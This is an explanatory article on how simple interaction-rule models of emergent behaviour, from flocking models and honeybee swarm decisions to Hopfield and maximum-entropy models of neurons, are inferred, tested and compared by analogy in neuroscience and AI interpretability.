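# How Simple-Rule Models of Emergent Behaviour Are Inferred and Tested in Neuroscience and AI Interpretability

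## What a simple-rule model is and what it is meant to explain

Emergent behaviour is a pattern in a whole system that no part shows alone and that can be described without tracking every part. The usual example is a flock of birds turning together. Researchers often try to explain such patterns with a simple-rule model, in which many parts follow a few stated rules, and they compute the behaviour of the whole from those rules. The central rule, called the interaction rule, sets how one part changes in response to others. The parts can be birds, nerve cells or the words inside a language model (a computer program that predicts text). The method first succeeded with magnets and flocks, whose parts are all alike. Neuroscientists now apply it to brains, and AI researchers to trained neural networks, although the parts of these systems differ from one another.

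### Boids and the Vicsek model

The best-known simple-rule model came out of computer animation. In *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, Reynolds (1987) set out to animate a flock without scripting each bird's path. He gave every simulated bird, or "boid", the same three rules, in order of priority: avoid collisions with nearby flockmates, match their velocity, and stay close to them. The program does not assign a leader or describe the flock as a whole. Later work, such as the review *New Trends in Kinetic Theory Towards the Complexity of Living Systems* (2025), calls the three rules separation, alignment and cohesion.

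Each rule produces a request to accelerate in some direction, and the program has to combine the requests. Reynolds first took a weighted average. That mostly worked, but near an obstacle a request to turn left could cancel a request to turn right, and the boid would fly into it. So he limited each boid's total acceleration and met the requests in order of priority until the limit was reached. In an early version, every boid steered towards the centre of the whole flock, and a scattered flock would collapse inwards all at once. When each boid responded only to nearby neighbours, flocks looked natural and could split around an obstacle.

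Reynolds admitted that the validity of his flocking simulation was hard to measure, and he relied partly on viewers recognising the result as a flock. He also suggested that one could test a theory of flocking "unambiguously" by simulating it and comparing the result with a real flock. This claim is too strong, because quite different rules can produce the same flock.

Boids have a lot of adjustable detail. In 1995 Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, cut the model down to alignment alone. N particles move at the same constant speed v on a square of side L whose opposite edges join up. At each time step, every particle takes the average direction of all the particles within a radius r, itself included, plus a random error:

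θ(t+1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ᵣ + Δθ

x(t+1) = x(t) + v(t)Δt

θ is a particle's heading, x its position and v(t) its velocity. The average ⟨θ⟩ᵣ is the direction of the sum of the neighbours' velocity vectors. Averaging the angles themselves could give the wrong direction, since headings of 350 and 10 degrees would average to 180 rather than 0. The error Δθ is a random number between −η/2 and η/2, in radians, so η sets the amount of noise. For a system of given size, the three adjustable parameters are the noise, the speed and the density N/L². Varying the speed over a hundredfold range made little difference.

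The particles' motion depended strongly on density and noise. With 300 particles, low noise (η = 0.1) and a box 25 radii wide, small groups formed and moved in different directions. In a box 5 radii wide, with the same noise and 25 times the density, all the particles ended up moving in one direction, which the rule does not specify. With higher noise (η = 2.0) and a box 7 radii wide, they moved more or less at random.

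To put a number on this, Vicsek and colleagues used an order parameter, a single number that summarises how organised the whole is. Theirs is the length of the summed velocities, divided by the length they would have if all the particles moved the same way:

vₐ = |v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N| / (N v)

Four particles with headings of 0, 0, 90 and 90 degrees have unit vectors (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). These sum to (2, 2), which has length 2.83, and dividing by four gives a vₐ of about 0.71. If all four are within range of each other and there is no noise, the rule turns every one of them to 45 degrees at the next step, and vₐ rises to 1. Headings of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees give a vₐ of 0, but so do headings of 0, 0, 180 and 180 degrees, even though those particles form two ordered groups moving in opposite directions. An order parameter measures one kind of organisation and does not detect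 others.

vₐ climbed from near 0 towards 1 when the researchers lowered the noise at fixed density or raised the density at fixed noise. They compared the noise to temperature in a magnet, where cooling lets the atoms' magnetic directions line up, and concluded that order sets in smoothly, as it does in many magnets.

### From rules to behaviour, and back

Computing the behaviour of the whole from given rules is called the forward problem. It can be hard even when the rules are simple, and the consequences of the Vicsek model's one-line rule are still not fully worked out. The smooth onset of order appeared in simulations of at most 10,000 particles, but it does not hold in much larger systems. There, as *The Physics of the Vicsek Model* (2015) recounts, the particles separate into distinct phases and the onset of order is abrupt. This took a decade to discover. Between disorder and uniform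 flocking, dense bands travel through a sparse, disordered gas. Three decades after the original paper, Duan, Chaté and colleagues (2026), in *Coexistence phase of the two-dimensional Vicsek model*, were still finding new band patterns in runs of around 100 million time steps. They also found that one local disturbance can destroy a regular arrangement of bands.

The inverse problem is to infer, from observed behaviour, the rules that could have produced it. Researchers face this problem when they try to explain brain recordings or a trained network. *Learning Interaction Kernels from Collective Steady States* (Hao, Maggioni and Zhong, 2026) studies it for particles that act on each other in pairs, with a strength that depends on distance. The task is to infer the function that relates distance to strength from snapshots of the group after it has settled into its final pattern. This is difficult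 partly because different functions can produce almost the same pattern. For example, when a group is at rest with no outside forces, the pushes and pulls on each particle cancel. They would still cancel if they were all twice as strong, so the resting pattern does not determine their overall strength.

Hao and colleagues nonetheless recovered the function in tests on nine kinds of simulated system, in some cases only up to that unknown scale. This is encouraging, but the method assumes that the parts interact in pairs, that their interaction depends on distance, and that each part's type is already known. With a brain or a language model, much of the work is finding out such things.

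### Growing a pattern is a minimum test

In *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*, Epstein (2005) argues that a model must reproduce a social pattern to explain it, but that reproducing the pattern is not enough. He defends the motto "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it", by which he means that an explanation must show how plausible individuals, acting on local information, could actually arrive at the pattern in reasonable time. To show why this is not enough, he uses a simulation of the Anasazi, a people of the ancient American Southwest. Simulated villagers might reach the settlement pattern that archaeologists observe by stumbling around backwards and blindfolded, but nobody would accept that as the explanation.

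Several more plausible sets of rules may also grow the same pattern. In his later essay, *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023), Epstein proposes searching for such sets by computer and welcomes finding many. He considers any set of rules that grows the pattern a candidate explanation, and says that choosing among candidates takes new data or experiments on the individuals themselves. The test is still useful because, in his experience, it is hard to find any rules that pass it.

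A later physics experiment is a cleaner example than the blindfolded villagers. In *Flocking by turning away*, Das, Ciarchi and colleagues (2024) put silica spheres three micrometres across, each with a metal coating on one half, in water between two electrodes. An alternating voltage makes the spheres propel themselves, repel each other and twist away from each other. The twisting would seem to prevent them from moving in a common direction, and at low density and speed they did move in all directions. At higher density and speed they flocked, and simulations with 2,500 to about 70,000 particles gave the same result. A particle with neighbours on both sides stays on course because, if it strays to the left, it comes closer to its left neighbour, which twists it back.

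Das and colleagues used essentially the same order parameter as Vicsek and colleagues, and in both systems order appears as density rises. Someone who knew only those facts could reasonably infer that the particles in both systems follow an alignment rule, but this would be wrong for the system Das and colleagues studied. Evidence about how pairs of particles interact can distinguish the two explanations. *Learning general pair interactions between self-propelled particles* (2025) analysed such interactions in an experimental flocking system and found repulsion together with a turning-away interaction. Biologists have also tested the Vicsek rule on marching locusts.

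### Emergence as a shorter description

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, propose a minimum requirement for calling a pattern emergent rather than merely large. It must be possible to replace many detailed variables with a few summary ones, which is called coarse-graining, and still predict what the system does. For example, engineers predict the flow of water from bulk quantities such as its mass and pressure, without following individual molecules.

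The Vicsek flock meets this definition of emergence. A full description of 300 particles takes 900 numbers, two for each position and one for each heading. Once the flock has formed, the common direction and vₐ are enough to predict where the group is going, because its centre moves a distance of v times vₐ in that direction at each step. The definition does not require a sudden change, and Krakauer and colleagues object when researchers call a language model's ability emergent because it seemed to appear abruptly as models grew.

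The definition also explains why the inverse problem is difficult. A summary is useful because it leaves out the details of the parts, but we cannot recover those details from the summary.

### When learning has shaped every part

Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, complex behaviour comes from simple interactions among simple, nearly identical parts, such as molecules. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the parts have absorbed structure from a complex environment through evolution or learning. The Vicsek model is of the first kind, but Krakauer and colleagues list real flocks under the second, since evolution shaped the birds. Presumably one rule can still describe a whole flock because evolution shaped all the birds of a species in much the same way.

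Brains do not have that advantage. A neuron, or nerve cell, sends brief electrical pulses called spikes and passes signals to other neurons across junctions called synapses, which vary in strength. Experience changes these strengths individually, so two neurons of the same type can end up doing quite different jobs.

Artificial neural networks use a simplified version of this scheme. An artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. With inputs of 1 and 0.5 and weights of 2 and −1, the sum is 1.5. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) points out that this greatly simplifies biological neurons, many of which are rhythmically active on their own. The weights are learned in training. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine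 Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes how an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the right answers, computes a measure of error called the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. One of the language models that Krakauer and colleagues discuss has 175 billion free parameters, compared with three in the Vicsek model.

This makes a small set of rules less likely, but still possible. A trained network may have no short description. Krakauer and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, training could fit the network to its data feature by feature, and no compact internal model would form. Havlík is more confident, and argues that large networks show genuine emergence of the kind found in physics and biology, because many simple units interact in a nonlinear way. That is a reason to expect a shorter description, but it does not provide one. Krakauer and colleagues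 ask for evidence from inside the network, which seems the better standard. Their own example shows how hard that standard is to meet. Researchers trained a network only on move sequences from the board game Othello and found what looked like an internal picture of the board, but another group described the same thing as a large collection of separate rules of thumb.

The training process certainly contains a short rule. Stein and Raidl treat training as a dynamical system whose parts are the weights, all updated by a single algorithm. The result also depends on the data and the starting weights. Havlík cites an experiment in which changing one starting weight by about one part in ten billion had as much effect as redrawing all of them. The other place to look for a short rule is inside the finished system, in a circuit, which is a subset of the system's parts and connections that produces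 one particular behaviour.

### Transformers, ablation and patching

Most work on circuits in language models concerns the transformer, the network design behind today's models. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the subsequent processing as parallel streams, one for each token, which the network updates layer by layer. Attention heads move information between the streams. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, then adds a mix of their information, weighted accordingly, to the token's stream. Ordinary artificial neurons process each stream separately. The model computes its prediction of the next token from the last token's stream.

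Researchers can test which parts matter by ablation, which means removing or silencing a part to see what changes. Neuroscientists damage or switch off cells. In an artificial network, ablation takes a line of code, but the choice of what replaces the missing activity still matters. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists zeros, the part's average activity, random values, and the part's activity on another input as possible replacements.

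The last option leads to activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines this as overwriting some of a model's internal activity during one run with activity saved from a run on a different input. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". A researcher runs it again with Italy in place of France, saves the activity of one attention head, and inserts that activity into the France run. If the answer shifts towards "Rome", the head carries information about which country the prompt names.

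Inserting normal activity into a run on altered input tests whether a part is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while the reverse swap tests whether the behaviour needs that part. The technique is now routine, although *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), another review, cites researchers who question how reliably such methods locate a behaviour inside a model.

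## How swarms, magnets and sandpiles supply candidate rules

Researchers often get the explanations they test with ablation and patching by analogy. They take a rule from a system they understand better, such as a flock, a magnet or a pile of sand, and apply it to a brain or a trained network. This approach led directly to a discovery in the case of honeybees choosing a nest. Other comparisons are vivid but have not yet produced a testable prediction.

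### How an analogy yields a hypothesis

In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse laid out scientific analogies as tables with two columns, one for the familiar system and one for the system under study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates her method with an eighteenth-century argument for life on other planets. Earth and Mars both orbit the sun, turn on an axis and have at least one moon. Known similarities like these make up the positive analogy, and known differences, such as Mars's thinner air, make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of facts about the familiar system that may or may not hold for the other, such as the fact that Earth supports life. The terms go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes.

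New hypotheses come from the neutral analogy, the properties of one system that may or may not hold in the other. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including colour, crooked path and noise. He knew that metal points attract electricity but not whether they attract lightning, so he called for an experiment to find out.

Hesse added that the property in question should be causally connected to the known similarities, and that no known difference should affect the essential causes. According to the encyclopedia, this is too strict, since Franklin knew of no causal link between his twelve properties and the attraction to points. Her conditions are still a good guide to which differences matter.

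In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) argues that people drawing an analogy transfer relations between objects and drop the objects' own attributes. When they compare an atom to the solar system, they infer that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow. They also prefer relations that are connected to one another. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, but only the difference in mass carries over, because it belongs to the same system of relations as the attraction and the orbit. By this standard, a good analogy between a flock and a brain would carry over an interaction rule together with its consequences.

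However, matching structure is not enough. In the encyclopedia's example, microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes suggest that Mars might have life. Present-day Mars is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but the added similarity is the cold, which makes life less likely.

Two systems can obey the same equation but work differently. The voltage difference along a wire is proportional to the current, just as the pressure difference along a pipe is proportional to the flow of an ideal fluid. Hesse called such shared mathematics a formal analogy. An engineer can use it to calculate one system's behaviour from the other's, but the equation does not explain why a wire resists current.

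### The brain as a murmuration

The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa's essay *The entangled brain* (2025) compares the brain to a murmuration, the swirling flock that starlings form at dusk. He is arguing against the idea that each brain area has its own function. In the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann divided the cortex, the brain's outer layer, into about 50 areas per hemisphere and believed that each had a particular job. Researchers have never completed the list of areas and jobs, because an area that seems to have one function usually turns out to take part in several.

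Pessoa concludes that the brain's functional unit is an ensemble of neurons, spread across several regions, that assembles for a task and then dissolves. For example, cells in the prefrontal cortex, hippocampus and amygdala form circuits for learning what is dangerous or safe. In macaque monkeys, about 60 per cent of pairs of cortical regions are directly connected, and even regions without a direct connection can show coordinated activity. He describes his framework as a minority view in neuroscience.

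The murmuration supports part of this, since it shows that a coordinated pattern can arise without a leader and that studying one bird in isolation would not reveal it. But the evidence for ensembles comes from anatomy and recordings, and does not depend on starlings. Pessoa also writes that highly interconnected systems have properties that "defy reductive analysis". Flocks are an odd example of this, because Reynolds and Vicsek both computed a flock's behaviour from rules for single birds.

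Hesse's table shows how far the comparison goes:

| Modelled flock | Brain | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| No bird directs the others | No known region directs all the others | Positive |
| The pattern belongs to the group | Many functions involve several regions | Positive |
| All birds are alike | Neurons differ in type and in what they have learned | Negative |
| Birds respond to whoever is near | Neurons signal along particular connections, some of them long | Negative |
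| Neighbours change from moment to moment | Cells stay put, and most connections last | Negative |
| A few rules produce the whole pattern | Unknown | Neutral |

The differences concern the interaction rule. Pessoa's own account of the human brain includes connections of 15 centimetres or more between lobes, and hub regions that route signals as major airports route passengers. The Vicsek model has nothing comparable. *Connecting the dots in ethology* (Gosztolai and Ramdya, 2021) notes that researchers usually treat a nervous system's wiring as fixed for the duration of a behaviour, while an animal group's network keeps changing and its interactions typically depend only on the animals' relative positions. *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* (Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra, 2025) adopts the terms "solid" brains for systems with lasting links, such as networks of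 neurons, and "liquid" brains for systems with brief encounters, such as ant colonies.

The neutral row is the interesting one, but Pessoa proposes no rule for how one region or neuron changes in response to another, so there is nothing to simulate and compare with a brain.

### Two populations competing to decide

Comparisons between brains and insect colonies have gone much further, because they include equations for how the parts interact. In a typical experiment on decisions, a monkey watches a noisy display of moving dots and looks left or right to report their direction. One population of neurons becomes more active as evidence for "left" builds up, another does the same for "right", and the monkey moves its eyes when one of them reaches a threshold. In 2001 the psychologists Marius Usher and James McClelland published a model of such choices with two competing accumulators, y₁ and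 y₂:

dy₁/dt = I₁ − k y₁ − w y₂ + noise

dy₂/dt = I₂ − k y₂ − w y₁ + noise

I₁ and I₂ are the strength of the evidence for each option, k is the rate at which accumulated evidence leaks away, and w is how strongly each accumulator inhibits the other. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for the lead, x = y₁ − y₂:

dx/dt = (I₁ − I₂) + (w − k)x + noise

A small lead grows if inhibition is stronger than the leak and tends to fade if inhibition is weaker. When the two are equal, the middle term vanishes and x adds up the difference in evidence. This special case, the drift-diffusion model, gives the best possible trade-off between speed and accuracy.

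Marshall, Bogacz and colleagues (2009) applied the same analysis to colonies choosing a new nest in *On optimal decision-making in brains and social insect colonies*. The accumulators are the groups of scouts committed to each site, and the colony decides when one group reaches a threshold size. The University of Bristol announced the work as the first theoretical link between brains and insect colonies, which Douglas Hofstadter and others had compared informally. In one of the colony models, scouts persuade rival scouts to switch directly to their own site. This model can also be reduced to the drift-diffusion model, so a colony that worked this way could in principle decide optimally.

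Models of neurons that inhibit each other and of insects that convert each other had therefore led to the same equation, so both mechanisms could do the same job. But we can't tell from the equation which mechanism real insects use, and direct conversion turned out to be a poor guess for honeybees.

### Finding inhibition in a honeybee swarm

In spring, several thousand worker bees leave their hive with the queen and cluster nearby while a few hundred scouts look for a new home. A returning scout advertises a site with a waggle dance, which lasts longer for a better site. "We thought it was just a race," the biologist Thomas Seeley told Live Science in *Head Butts & Waggle Dances*. On that view, scouts recruited for their own site without hindering scouts from other sites.

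Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012) explain in *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* that they looked for inhibition between groups of scouts because it was so important in neural models. Their candidate was the stop signal. A bee that has met danger at a food source butts her head against nestmates dancing for that source and vibrates briefly at about 350 hertz. One signal rarely ends a dance, but many together make the dancer more likely to stop.

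The researchers first checked that house-hunting scouts use the signal. They filmed 40 dancers on two swarms, and 23 of them received 109 stop signals in total. They then recorded 109 dances on three other swarms and found that the 525 signals in them clustered towards the ends of the dances. Even in long dances the signals came mostly at the end, whereas many should have come midway through if signals had merely become more common as a dance went on.

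For the main experiment, the team took two swarms, one at a time, to an island without natural nest sites and offered each a choice between two identical boxes. They marked visitors to one box with pink paint and visitors to the other with yellow. They filmed the dances and followed dancers with a microphone to find out who was signalling to whom. While the swarms were deciding, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts marked at the other box and only 24 from scouts marked at their own. After the decision the pattern disappeared. Dancers received 185 signals from scouts marked at the other box and 210 from scouts marked at their own, roughly in proportion to the number of marked scouts.

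Two further swarms had only one box to consider. During the decision, 26 per cent of their dancers received stop signals, compared with 66 per cent when there were two boxes, as one would expect if scouts use the signal mainly against a rival site.

In the neural models, each population inhibits the other. Nobody knew whether scouts did the same, so this was part of the neutral analogy. The counts of 213 and 24 showed that they did, though in only two swarms. The counts do not by themselves show what the inhibition achieves, so Seeley and colleagues used a model to study that.

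### Similar decisions by different routes

Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analysed the model in more detail. For two equally good sites, and leaving out noise, its equations are:

dy_A/dt = γu + ρ y_A u − α y_A − σ y_A y_B

dy_B/dt = γu + ρ y_B u − α y_B − σ y_A y_B

y_A and y_B are the shares of scouts committed to each site, and u = 1 − y_A − y_B is the uncommitted share. Uncommitted scouts discover a site by themselves at rate γ, and committed scouts recruit them at rate ρ. Committed scouts lose interest at rate α. The last term describes stop signals, which turn a rival's scouts back into uncommitted ones at rate σ.

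Subtracting one equation from the other gives the lead, x = y_A − y_B:

dx/dt = (ρu − α)x

The stop signals cancel out because each side loses scouts to them equally fast. They help the larger group indirectly, by keeping more scouts uncommitted. The larger group recruits more of these scouts, and its lead grows once recruitment outpaces loss of interest (ρu > α). In the Usher-McClelland model, by contrast, inhibition widens the lead directly, through w. In both models, inhibition breaks a tie once it exceeds a threshold.

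The outcome also depends on which dancers receive the signals. If scouts butted every dancer they met, the larger group would receive more signals from its own members and its lead would shrink. Seeley and colleagues found that this version of the model stays deadlocked between equal sites. Direct conversion, the mechanism in the earlier optimal model, also stays deadlocked if scouts lose even a little interest over time.

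Pais and colleagues tied the rates to a site's value v, with discovery and recruitment at rate v and loss of interest at rate 1/v. A swarm then breaks a tie between two equal sites only if σ exceeds 4v³/(v² − 1)², which is about 3.6 for sites of value 2 and about 1.7 for sites of value 3. With σ = 2, a swarm would stay undecided between two sites of value 2, leaving scouts free to find something better, but would settle at random on one of two sites of value 3. That seems a sensible way to choose a home, but the researchers found evidence that the model does not reach the optimal trade-off between speed and accuracy under the settings they considered. The more realistic mechanism had therefore lost some of the mathematical similarity that made the comparison with brains attractive.

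"Inhibition" can refer to several different interaction rules. *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of honeybees foraging in dynamic environments* compares four forms of inhibition, including direct switching and stop signals that target only rivals, in a model of bees choosing between feeders. The form strongly affects how well the colony adapts when the feeders change.

### Rules from magnets and sandpiles

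In a magnet, each atom behaves like a tiny compass needle, or spin, and in simple models it points either up or down. Pairs of spins influence each other to point the same way or opposite ways. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield used this picture to build a model of memory. His neurons are either active (+1) or inactive (−1), and they take turns to update. Each adds up the states of the others, weighted by the strength of its connections to them, and takes the sign of the total:

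sᵢ = sign(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ)

A network stores a pattern by setting the weight between two neurons to +1 if they have the same state in the pattern and to −1 if they differ. If four neurons store the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1) and start from a damaged version, (+1, +1, −1, +1), the fourth neuron receives −1 from each of the others, a total of −3. It therefore switches to −1, which restores the pattern.

What carries over from the magnet is a quantity called energy:

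E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

In the example, the network's energy falls from 0 to −6. Hopfield showed that no update can raise the energy, so the network must eventually stop changing, and the stored patterns are states where it can stop. The proof requires every connection to be equally strong in both directions. This is natural for spins but not for synapses, which mostly carry signals one way. However, each connection has its own strength, set by the stored patterns, so the model avoids one of the main weaknesses of the flock comparison. The model also led to further work, including magnet models fitted to recordings of real neurons.

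Physicists have also applied the analogy elsewhere. The magazine *Prospect* describes how the physicist Giorgio Parisi, who works on abrupt changes in matter made of things like atoms and spins, came to study starlings.

The sandpile model, which Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld published in 1987, supplies a different rule. Grains fall one by one onto a grid. A square that reaches four grains topples and passes one to each of its four neighbours, which may topple in turn. The pile builds up to a state in which the next grain may cause an avalanche of almost any size. A neuron also collects inputs until it reaches a threshold and then passes a signal on, so some researchers look for similar avalanches in brains. But sand only moves between squares, whereas one spike can excite thousands of cells, and some neurons make their neighbours less likely to fire. Matching statistics alone would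 not show that avalanches spread in the same way in both systems.

### How simple are the members of a swarm?

These models treat the parts as simple and usually as identical. Research on insects and neurons has cast doubt on this. Gompper, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *The 2024 Motile Active Matter Roadmap*, stress that living agents sense their surroundings, process the information and adjust their motion. Often one agent responds to another that does not respond to it. *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* describes individual honeybees as responding differently to signals, depending on factors such as genetics and motivation.

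Single insects also make decisions. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, point out that an ant and its colony may use different mechanisms. Having many options impairs a lone ant's choices more than a colony's. Neurons are also complex. Harré and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which approximating the responses of a single cortical neuron took an artificial network of five to eight layers.

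A model can sometimes ignore such details because they average out, but in some cases the differences between members explain the group's behaviour. In *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017) asked how a group, such as the neurons in a brain, can choose the best option if each member can only answer yes or no. They proposed that it can do so if its members have different thresholds for saying yes. If ten ants have thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, a site that scores 7 gets seven votes and a site that scores 4 gets four. If every ant had a threshold of 3, both sites would get ten votes and the colony could not tell them apart. In experiments, colonies of the ant *Myrmica kotokui* preferred the better of two options, and their workers did have varied thresholds.

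### "Circuit" and "module" in artificial networks

Artificial networks began as an analogy. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) recounts that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, trying to describe the nervous system in 1943, proposed treating each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off. Their idea became a foundation of AI, but it left out the brain's great variety of cells.

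Researchers who study trained networks have again borrowed from neuroscience, most visibly the word "circuit", which in neuroscience refers to connected cells that work together. In both brains and artificial networks, many units pass signals through connections of different strengths, so it makes sense to borrow ablation as well.

Brain circuits and transformer circuits also differ greatly. Neurons in a circuit are connected by physical synapses, either directly or through other cells. Attention heads in a transformer have no dedicated connections to each other and communicate only through the tokens' streams, which any later part of the model can read. A transformer also applies the same weights to every token, and researchers can read and change all of them exactly. Whether a transformer's behaviours divide into separate circuits is still an open question, which makes it part of the neutral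 analogy. The word "circuit" encourages people to expect that they do, but Pessoa's argument that brain functions overlap is a reason for caution about assuming separate circuits even in the brain.

A borrowed word can change meaning. In *The Generalist Brain Module*, Kvalsund and Lepperød (2025) trace how AI researchers came to use "module" mostly for a specialised, sparsely connected unit. They are more interested in an older hypothesis that the cortex repeats the same small column of cells throughout, with each copy taking on whatever job its inputs require. They treat the columns as a kind of swarm and review artificial networks built on this plan. If all the modules share one set of weights, adding more requires no new parameters, and some robots built this way can keep working after losing a limb.

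Neuroscientists dispute whether columns have a specific purpose. This may not matter to an engineer, since a design inspired by a wrong theory of the brain can still work, but an explanation of the brain fails if the theory is wrong.

### Ant colonies and random forests

Fokoué, Babbitt and Levental (2026) say in *Decorrelation, Diversity, and Emergent Intelligence* that ant colonies and random forests are isomorphic, meaning that their parts and operations correspond one to one. A random forest is a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by a series of questions. To make the trees differ, the method trains each on a random sample of the data and lets it consider only a random selection of features at each question. According to the paper, ants that explore at random make a colony's assessments diverse in the same way.

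The main shared equation gives the variance of an average, which measures how much it fluctuates:

variance = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M

M is the number of trees or ants, σ² is the variance of each one's estimate, and ρ is the correlation between any two estimates. With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.2, the average of a hundred trees' estimates has a variance of 0.208. Adding trees can't bring the variance below 0.2, so making the trees less correlated would help more.

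This is useful, but it is true of any average of equally variable and equally correlated numbers, including the readings of a hundred thermometers in one room. Fokoué and colleagues acknowledge that a colony's estimate "is not a simple average", since it emerges as ants recruit one another, but they treat it as one to keep the mathematics manageable. The equation follows from that assumption and reveals little about ants. Recruitment is the colony's interaction rule, and a random forest has no equivalent because its trees never respond to each other.

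The correspondence has other problems. It matches the share of features available at each question with the share of ants that explore alone, and correlation is supposed to fall as either share rises. But the paper's own experiment shows that trees become more alike when they can use more features. Its graphs reverse the scale for the forests, which makes the two curves line up. The ants in those graphs are simulated. The paper also treats ants as identical, although *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes research showing that workers of *Temnothorax albipennis*, the species it discusses, vary in their thresholds for accepting a site.

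The paper makes testable predictions. For example, the correlation between real ants' assessments should decrease linearly as more of them explore independently, which researchers could check by tracking a colony. A positive result would support this relationship, but it would not show that recruitment works by averaging.

### The case for and against metaphors

Analogies take little effort to make, and they can help scientists decide what to observe. Without the neural models, Seeley and colleagues might not have thought to count which scouts were butting which dancers. An analogy can also lead to a true law when two phenomena share an equation but have different causes. In 1769 Joseph Priestley noted that a hollow charged sphere exerts no electrical influence inside itself, just as a hollow shell exerts no gravity inside. He correctly inferred that electrical force, like gravity, weakens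 with the square of distance.

Some mathematical tools also transfer between systems without any claim that the systems share a mechanism. Gosztolai and Ramdya describe a study that applied the mathematics of controlling networks to the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* to predict which neurons it needs for normal movement. The same mathematics applies to groups of ants because it concerns how the parts of a network are connected.

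An analogy can shape what scientists look for long after it has stopped being useful. In the nineteenth century, some physicists thought that atoms give off light as tuning forks give off sound, so they searched the colours of light for the patterns of musical vibration. Quantum mechanics later gave an entirely different explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns that some analogies never break down in this way, because researchers keep producing data that fit them.

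People also tend to choose analogies by surface resemblance. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports an experiment in which participants were asked for a persuasive analogy for a scenario that secretly matched the plot of a film they had seen. When the scenario also resembled the film on the surface, 70 per cent used the film, compared with 30 per cent when only the underlying relations matched. A brain scan with shifting patches of activity may look like a murmuration, which makes the comparison easy to think of. Head-butting bees look nothing like neurons, and researchers needed a model of what inhibits what to connect the two.

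## Fitting pairwise rules to recordings of neurons

Researchers can rarely watch one neuron influence another as directly as Seeley and colleagues could film one bee butting another, but they can record when many neurons fire and try to infer the interactions from those recordings. One widely used method takes the magnet model behind Hopfield's memory network and calculates its connections from the recordings. In *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons*, Meshulam and Bialek (2024) argue that some of these models, which most people would once have called metaphors, now match experiments as precisely as theories do elsewhere in physics.

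### The least structured model

Researchers first divide a recording into short time bins, often 20 milliseconds long. They label a neuron +1 in each bin where it fires and −1 where it stays silent. Ten neurons can produce 1,024 patterns, but 100 neurons can produce about 10³⁰, far too many to measure one by one. So researchers measure only how often each neuron fires and how often each pair fires together.

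Infinitely many probability distributions agree with those measurements. The method picks the one with the highest entropy:

S = −Σ P log₂ P

The sum runs over all the patterns, and P is the probability of each. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss with a certain result has 0. Any distribution with less entropy would contain structure that the measurements do not require. The winner is called the maximum entropy model, because it matches the chosen measurements and is otherwise as random as possible. For firing rates and pairs, it always has this form:

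P(σ₁, …, σ_N) = (1/Z) exp(Σᵢ hᵢσᵢ + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Jᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ)

N is the number of neurons and σᵢ is the state of neuron i, either +1 or −1. The bias hᵢ is positive if the neuron tends to fire and negative if it tends to stay silent. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if neurons i and j tend to be in the same state and negative if they tend to differ. The ½ corrects for counting every pair twice in the sum, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists know this formula as the Ising model of a magnet. A computer adjusts the biases and couplings until the model's firing rates and correlations match the measured ones.

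Researchers must still choose which features of the recordings the model should match. In *Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons*, Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2013) stress that this choice is a hypothesis to be tested. The basic version of the method also treats each time bin separately, so it describes which neurons fire together but not what they do next.

### A two-neuron example

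Suppose that two neurons each fire in 10 per cent of bins. If they were independent, both would fire in 1 per cent of bins, but in fact both fire in 5 per cent. Each therefore fires alone in 5 per cent, and both are silent in the remaining 85 per cent. To find the coupling, multiply the probabilities of the two matching patterns and divide by those of the two mismatched ones. The biases and Z cancel, which leaves e⁴ᴶ:

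J = ¼ ln[(0.05 × 0.85) / (0.05 × 0.05)] = ¼ ln 17 ≈ 0.71

Independent neurons would give (0.01 × 0.81) / (0.09 × 0.09) = 1, and so a J of 0.

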